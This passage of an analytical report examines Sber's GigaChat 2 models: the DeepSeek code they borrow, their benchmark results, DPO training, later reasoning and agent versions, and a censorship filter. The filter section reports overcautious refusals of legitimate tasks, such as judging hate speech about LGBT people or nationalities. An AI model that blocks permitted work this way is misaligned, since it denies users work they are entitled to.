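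The best evidence of borrowing concerns the small open model. Its download page, *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, which Sber published under its account for open models, ai-sage, includes files called "modelling_deepseek.py" and "configuration_deepseek.py" alongside the weights. Sber evidently used or adapted DeepSeek's code. *GigaChat Family* also credits DeepSeek's research for the way the model's router encourages its experts to specialise.

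The team made its own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, after comparing more than a hundred candidates. That fits Sber's account, because training adapts a model's weights to one tokenizer, and they become much less useful with another. It isn't proof, since developers can retrain a borrowed model with a new tokenizer.

There is no comparable evidence about the first-generation MAX. Dubow seems to have attributed the small model's size and context window to MAX, and he may have made the same mistake about its code.

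The link with DeepSeek V3 belongs to a later generation, GigaChat 3, which Sber's developers describe as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on their own data. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, too late to influence the first-generation MAX and only eleven weeks before Sber launched GigaChat 2.

In July 2026 bne IntelliNews reported on tests of the main Russian models by Novaya Gazeta Europe, an independent Russian newspaper published abroad. The newspaper found that the models from Yandex, T-Bank, MTS and Wildberries were all based on Alibaba's Qwen, and that only GigaChat was not. Yandex acknowledges its use of Qwen and says that starting from the existing weights made a full training cycle about ten times faster.

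The difference now also matters in law, because a Russian act passed that month distinguishes "sovereign" AI, which a Russian company develops entirely by itself, from "national" AI, which may use open-source foreign components.

By then Sber had already released GigaChat 3 and was moving on to GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, so Novaya Gazeta Europe probably tested one of these newer generations. Its finding suggests that Sber could train a large model without borrowed weights, which makes the company's account of GigaChat 2 more believable. But Sber has never published GigaChat 2's weights, so outsiders cannot compare them with DeepSeek's or Qwen's. The newspaper also found that GigaChat failed at fairly basic tasks, but bne IntelliNews doesn't specify the tasks or the model version, so that result is weak evidence about GigaChat 2.

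### What GigaChat would not discuss

Mironenko wrote that Russian chatbots cannot discuss the war, LGBT rights or criticism of Vladimir Putin, and that Sber's separate "censorship model" was so strict that it made GigaChat "simply unusable". The article dates from after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, so it may describe the first generation of GigaChat.

In January 2025, journalists at Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, ran a small test of GigaChat for *'Certain topics are temporarily restricted'*. They asked it what had happened on 24 February 2022, how Alexei Navalny died and what kind of political regime Russia has. Each time it replied with a stock message about language models and restricted topics. It also refused a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but described the killings frankly when asked about the "Tank Man" photograph. Meduza said the test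 was not scientific, but the identical refusals and the dependence on wording are what one would expect from a filter that screens messages separately from the model.

In the ethics statement of *GigaChat Family*, Sber's researchers acknowledge their censorship filter just after writing that their research should not contribute to censorship.

A later check of GigaChat 3 suggests that the filter does more of the blocking than the model. In *iva s shortform*, LessWrong forum user iva ran the published weights directly and asked 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia. The model refused two in English and three in Russian, and three of its Russian answers had a pro-Russian bias. A Qwen model showed a bias towards the Chinese Communist Party in 19 of 21 answers to similar questions about China. The test was quick and another AI model judged the answers. GigaChat 2 may also behave differently.

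Sber's researchers also reported that Max matched the human score of 0.948 for harmlessness on ruHHH, which tests whether a model can recognise honest, helpful and harmless behaviour. The published scores fit a set of 58 questions, so Max got 55 right, against 54 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50 for GPT-4o and 46 for DeepSeek V3. Max can evidently tell which behaviour is less harmful, but the test doesn't measure how often the service blocks a reasonable question.

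MERA's hate-speech test, *ruHateSpeech*, has 265 items. Each gives a remark, two replies and a target group, and the model must say which reply is toxic towards that group. Max scored 0.645 overall, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4o, but its results varied widely between groups, and it scored zero when the target group was LGBT people.

MERA doesn't give the number of items in each group, and a score of zero means little if a group has only two or three items. The group sizes can be worked out from the scores, because each score is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of items. Only certain sizes fit both Max's scores and those of a set of random answers that MERA also lists. The sizes below fit both and add up to 265.

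| Target group | Items | Max: correct | Random answers: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 108 | 92 | 50 |
| Men | 35 | 22 | 19 |
| LGBT people | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Nationalities | 37 | 6 | 17 |
| Migrants | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Other | 61 | 49 | 23 |

Seven items are too few to draw any conclusion about migrants. On LGBT people, Max got all 17 items wrong, which a model guessing at random would do less than once in 100,000 tries. Its six out of 37 on nationalities is also far below what guessing would give. To score this low by answering, Max would have to recognise the toxic reply and then reliably choose the other one, which is hard to believe of a model that got 85 per cent right on women. It is much more likely that the filter blocked most of these items and MERA marked the refusals as wrong.

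Results on ruDetox, another MERA task, suggest the same thing. The model must rewrite a toxic message politely while keeping its meaning. Max scored 0.167 overall and GPT-4o 0.379. Max's answers scored 0.725 for fluency and 0.764 for avoiding toxicity, but only 0.277 for keeping the meaning. A stock refusal would get similar scores, because it is fluent and polite but unrelated to the original message.

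GigaChat 2 Max answered nearly all of MERA's elementary science questions correctly, so "unusable" is too strong. But the filter can prevent some legitimate uses. For example, a company that wanted Max to find hateful comments about gay people or ethnic minorities would probably get a refusal for many of the comments it most needed to catch.

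## Could GigaChat 2 reason, and what did the later 2025 updates change?

The meaning of "reason" was changing when Sber told companies in March 2025 that they could build agents able to "reason" on GigaChat 2. Until late 2024, it mostly meant solving a problem in several steps. A model can do this when a user asks it to think step by step, and an agent does something similar when it looks up an order, checks the refund rules and then writes to the customer. OpenAI then released o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, both trained to work through a problem at length before answering, checking their steps and starting again when an approach fails. Developers call these reasoning models. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, at the start of 2025 models used such strategies only when prompted, but most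 new ones now use them by default.

GigaChat 2 could reason in the older sense of working through a problem in a handful of steps. The evidence is Max's score of 95.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of word problems of this kind, although a later measurement published by Sber's ai-sage account put it at 90.5 per cent. But Max was not a reasoning model. *GigaChat Family*, a paper by Sber's researchers, says that the models lack advanced reasoning abilities like those of DeepSeek-R1 and may therefore struggle with complex problems and logical inference. The paper doesn't mention Max by name when listing this limitation, but it doesn't exempt it either.

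The distinction matters because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will solve about 90 per cent of five-step problems but only 36 per cent of fifty-step ones. A model that has learned to check its work can recover from some of its mistakes. An agent will probably need that ability to find a bug in a large program, but may never need it to answer routine complaints.

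Sber's claim was therefore loose but not false. But R1 had been out for seven weeks and had been widely reported, so a customer could easily have taken the word to mean more than GigaChat 2 offered.

### The reasoning version Sber promised in June 2025

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, told Reuters in June 2025 that a GigaChat with reasoning functions would come out "in the near future" and that he was already testing a beta version. He also said the new model would be "capable of scientific research" (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, 2025, *Russia's Sberbank plans to unveil LLM with reasoning capacity*).

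The next day www1.ru (2025) reported that Sber had presented a "Conduct Research" function at the St Petersburg economic forum. With it, GigaChat could gather material from several sources in stages and turn it into a structured report, for example on trends in the Russian property market. A model can search and summarise in stages without any training in long reasoning, so the function didn't fulfil Vedyakhin's promise.

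Sber's Russian competitors moved faster on reasoning. Yandex had announced reasoning in its search engine in May. In July 2025 T-Bank released a model that could either answer directly or reason first, according to www1.ru's *T-Bank Launches Russian Language Model T-Pro 2.0* (2025). Sber did not release GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning until 10 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the interview.

Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, then called GigaChat the only Russian model with a reasoning mode, in a statement published in NewsProm.Ru's *Новая reasoning-нейросеть Сбера стала доступна пользователям и разработчикам* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Сбер» выпустил первую в России открытую модель ИИ с режимом рассуждений* (2026) reported the narrower claim that it was the only *open* one. *T-pro 2.0*, a paper by T-Bank's developers, describes a model with open weights and a reasoning mode, which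 contradicts both claims. Frolov's claim holds only if "Russian" excludes models built on foreign weights, since T-Bank's are built on Qwen.

### Harder tests of mathematics and science

In November 2025 Sber released the weights of two new models, GigaChat Ultra Preview and the much smaller Lightning, as Hipolito (2025) reported in *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media*. Ultra Preview has 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for each token. For the first time, outsiders could download and examine a flagship GigaChat, although few could afford to run it. Sber's sample settings for the next version, 3.1 Ultra, spread the model over 16 graphics processors in two machines.

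Ultra Preview was also faster than GigaChat 2 Max, writing twice as quickly according to a Sber announcement printed by Capital Ethiopia. Sber attributes the speedup to Ultra Preview's mixture-of-experts design, so Max was probably a conventional model without one.

The model card for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra gives new measurements of GigaChat 2 Max and compares it with its successors and DeepSeek V3-0324.

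| Test | GigaChat 2 Max | Ultra Preview | 3.1 Ultra | DeepSeek V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| MATH-500 | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.892 | 0.876 |
| T-Math | 0.130 | 0.145 | 0.296 | 0.145 |
| GPQA | 0.440 | 0.422 | 0.460 | 0.498 |
| Arena average (out of 100) | 59.1 | 43.6 | 81.6 | 74.4 |

AIME is an American examination for strong high-school mathematics students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works, and most questions need insight as well as a long calculation. The scores are all multiples of one sixtieth, so Sber probably used 60 questions, or 30 questions twice. Max got five of the 60 right and DeepSeek got 16.

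MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, many of them easier than AIME's. Max got 142 wrong and DeepSeek 62. The gap almost closes on T-Math, a Russian-language test that T-Bank published with its reasoning model. The scores are consistent with Max solving 43 of 331 problems and DeepSeek 48. Working in Russian may have helped Max, but both models solved so few problems that the test hardly distinguishes them.

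GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be difficult even for someone with a search engine. Guessing would score 0.25. On the full set of 448 questions, Max would trail DeepSeek by 26 questions, a gap too small to mean much by itself.

When Sber had the models write out their steps on GPQA, Ultra Preview rose from 0.422 to 0.557, while Max rose only from 0.440 to 0.471. The two versions of the test also differ in that only the one without written steps gives the model five sample questions first. Even so, Max started slightly ahead and ended well behind, so it seems to have known about as much science as its successor but been worse at using it.

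These results weaken Sber's launch claim about the exact sciences but can't refute it, because V3-0324 is newer than the DeepSeek model Sber named. Sber also can't attribute the gap to a lack of reasoning training, because V3-0324 isn't a reasoning model either. Even without the comparison, a model that solves one AIME question in twelve is a poor choice for difficult mathematics.

Later GigaChat models did better. In March 2026, one of them took an exam set by professors at the Russian technical university Skoltech. It answered 76.9 per cent of 500 computer science questions correctly and earned an overall grade of "good", according to Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026).

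### Why the stronger model lost in the arena

Ultra Preview scored higher than Max on seven of the ten knowledge, mathematics and coding tests for which Sber gives both scores, and trailed by less than two percentage points on the other three. But it lost to Max in all four of Sber's arena tests, in which a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. On Arena Hard RU, a set of difficult Russian prompts, it scored 39.0 to Max's 61.7.

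A multiple-choice test scores only the chosen letter, while the judge in an arena test sees the whole answer, including whether it is clear, well laid out and free of repetitive loops. Developers usually train for these qualities in a late stage of training, with a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). Sber left this stage out of the preview and added it in 3.1.

DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected one *y_l*. For each answer, the training program calculates how much more likely the model is to write it than a frozen earlier copy of the model, the reference:

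*r*(*y*) = log [ π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ]

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the frozen copy. The program then adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ( β_w · *r*(*y_w*) − β_l · *r*(*y_l*) )

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the two β values set how much each answer counts. The quantity falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely.

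Ordinary DPO uses the same β for the good and bad answers, so only the difference between them matters. Training can lower the loss even while both answers become less likely, as long as the bad one's probability drops faster. Sber's researchers blamed this for invented facts and unstable behaviour in their small open model. They gave the good answer its own weight and added a term to keep its probability up.

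Max was almost certainly trained with DPO, since *GigaChat Family* mentions DPO data for the commercial models. Such training may have little effect on other tests. The small open model scored 0.511 on MERA with DPO and 0.512 without it, and 0.600 with DPO and 0.598 without it on the Russian MMLU. So Ultra Preview could quite possibly have done better than Max on knowledge tests and still have written answers that judges liked less.

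The 3.1 version partly supports this explanation. Sber built its preference pairs for DPO from the preview's own answers, to correct mistakes the model really made, including falling into loops. The arena average then rose by 38 points. But Sber also added harder material in mathematics and science, checked the formatting of its training examples more strictly and rewrote its style guidelines. AIME and T-Math scores more than doubled, which preference training alone would be unlikely to achieve. Sber has not published a version with DPO as the only change, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 38 points came from DPO.

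Arena scores for Sber's small models also fell and then recovered. FriendliAI's *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B*, a copy of Sber's model card, lists arena averages of 28.1 for GigaChat 2 Lite, 19.3 for the first Lightning and 51.2 for its 3.1 update.

*GigaChat Family* acknowledges that Sber tuned its models to write long, attractive answers, which some users find wordy. An arena judge may prefer such answers, which could also help explain Max's win over Ultra Preview. Even so, DeepSeek V3-0324 beat Max by an average of 15 points in these tests, several of which were in Russian, the language in which Sber said its model was strongest.

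### How far behind Sber said it was

In November 2025 Sber described Max as comparable to "ChatGPT 4.0" and Ultra Preview as comparable to "ChatGPT 5.0". The claim for Max is reasonable, and more modest than the launch claim that it beat GPT-4o. The claim for Ultra Preview is much harder to accept. The model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* gives scores of 55.5, 38.3 and 38.2 for the older 3.1 Ultra in three arena tests against GPT-5. If 50 means a draw, as it normally does, 3.1 Ultra lost two of the three. Ultra Preview had been far weaker than 3.1 in Sber's earlier arena tests. Unlike GPT-5, Ultra Preview also could not reason at length before answering.

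Vedyakhin had been more cautious in his June 2025 interview, when he estimated that Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China. Even that was optimistic for reasoning models. OpenAI had released its first one nine months before the interview, and Sber released its own almost fifteen months after it. That put Sber two years behind OpenAI and about twenty months behind DeepSeek-R1.

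By June 2026 Vedyakhin had conceded that Sber's sovereign models would at first be less capable than foreign ones. This admission is a better argument for GigaChat than the comparisons with ChatGPT, because a customer that needs a domestic supplier may sensibly accept a weaker model if it knows how much weaker the model is for its intended work.

### Agents that could do more of the work

Sber never published scores for GigaChat 2 on the standard tests of agents, although agents were a large part of its pitch to businesses. The first useful figures came with GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026. That model has 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active, and Sber trained it partly by online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new answers during training and learns from their ratings.

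| Test | What the agent must do | 3.1 Ultra | 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench | help a customer by using a company's software | 41.9 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fix real bugs in Python projects | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | complete jobs by typing computer commands | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |

GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was about level with DeepSeek V3.2 on the first two tests and far behind on the third. The column for 3.1 Ultra is more useful for judging GigaChat 2. That model was much better than Max at mathematics and in the arena tests but still fixed fewer than one bug in eleven, so Max would probably have done no better. Companies could build agents on Max for short, well-defined jobs, but the launch announcement gave them little information about its limits.

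GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, released that September, was built from 3.5 Ultra. Sber had the model solve mathematics and programming problems in several ways, used an automatic check to select the successful attempts, and trained the model further on them. In *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*, written for the technology site iXBT, Dexter (2026) explains that users turn the mode on with a button and that the model may use tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem. Business customers got access through the provider Cloud.ru on 23 September, according to CNews' *Cloud.ru открыл бизнесу доступ к новой модели GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning* (2026).

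The gains from reasoning show how much GigaChat 2 lacked without it. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the score rose from 56 without reasoning to 85 with it, and on IFBench, which tests complicated instructions, it rose from 44 to 77. Sber also reported a rise from 64 to 80 on Natural Plan, a test of planning trips and meetings, but the starting score conflicts with its July model card, which gives 3.5 Ultra only 27. The starting scores for the other two tests match the card. Sber must have changed the model or the way it ran the test, and hasn't said which.

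On 26 November 2026 Sber released GigaChat 4, which combines quick answers and reasoning in one model with 708 billion parameters. It can work in the background for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), based on information from Sber, adds that a Russian model can now work with files, code and outside services in this way, as leading foreign models already could.

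Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, reports that GigaChat 4 scored 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified with reasoning and 80.8 without. The difference may be so small because an agent fixing a bug already works in steps, reading files and running tests. On DeepSWE, which has longer programming tasks, GigaChat 4 scored 35.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 74.3.
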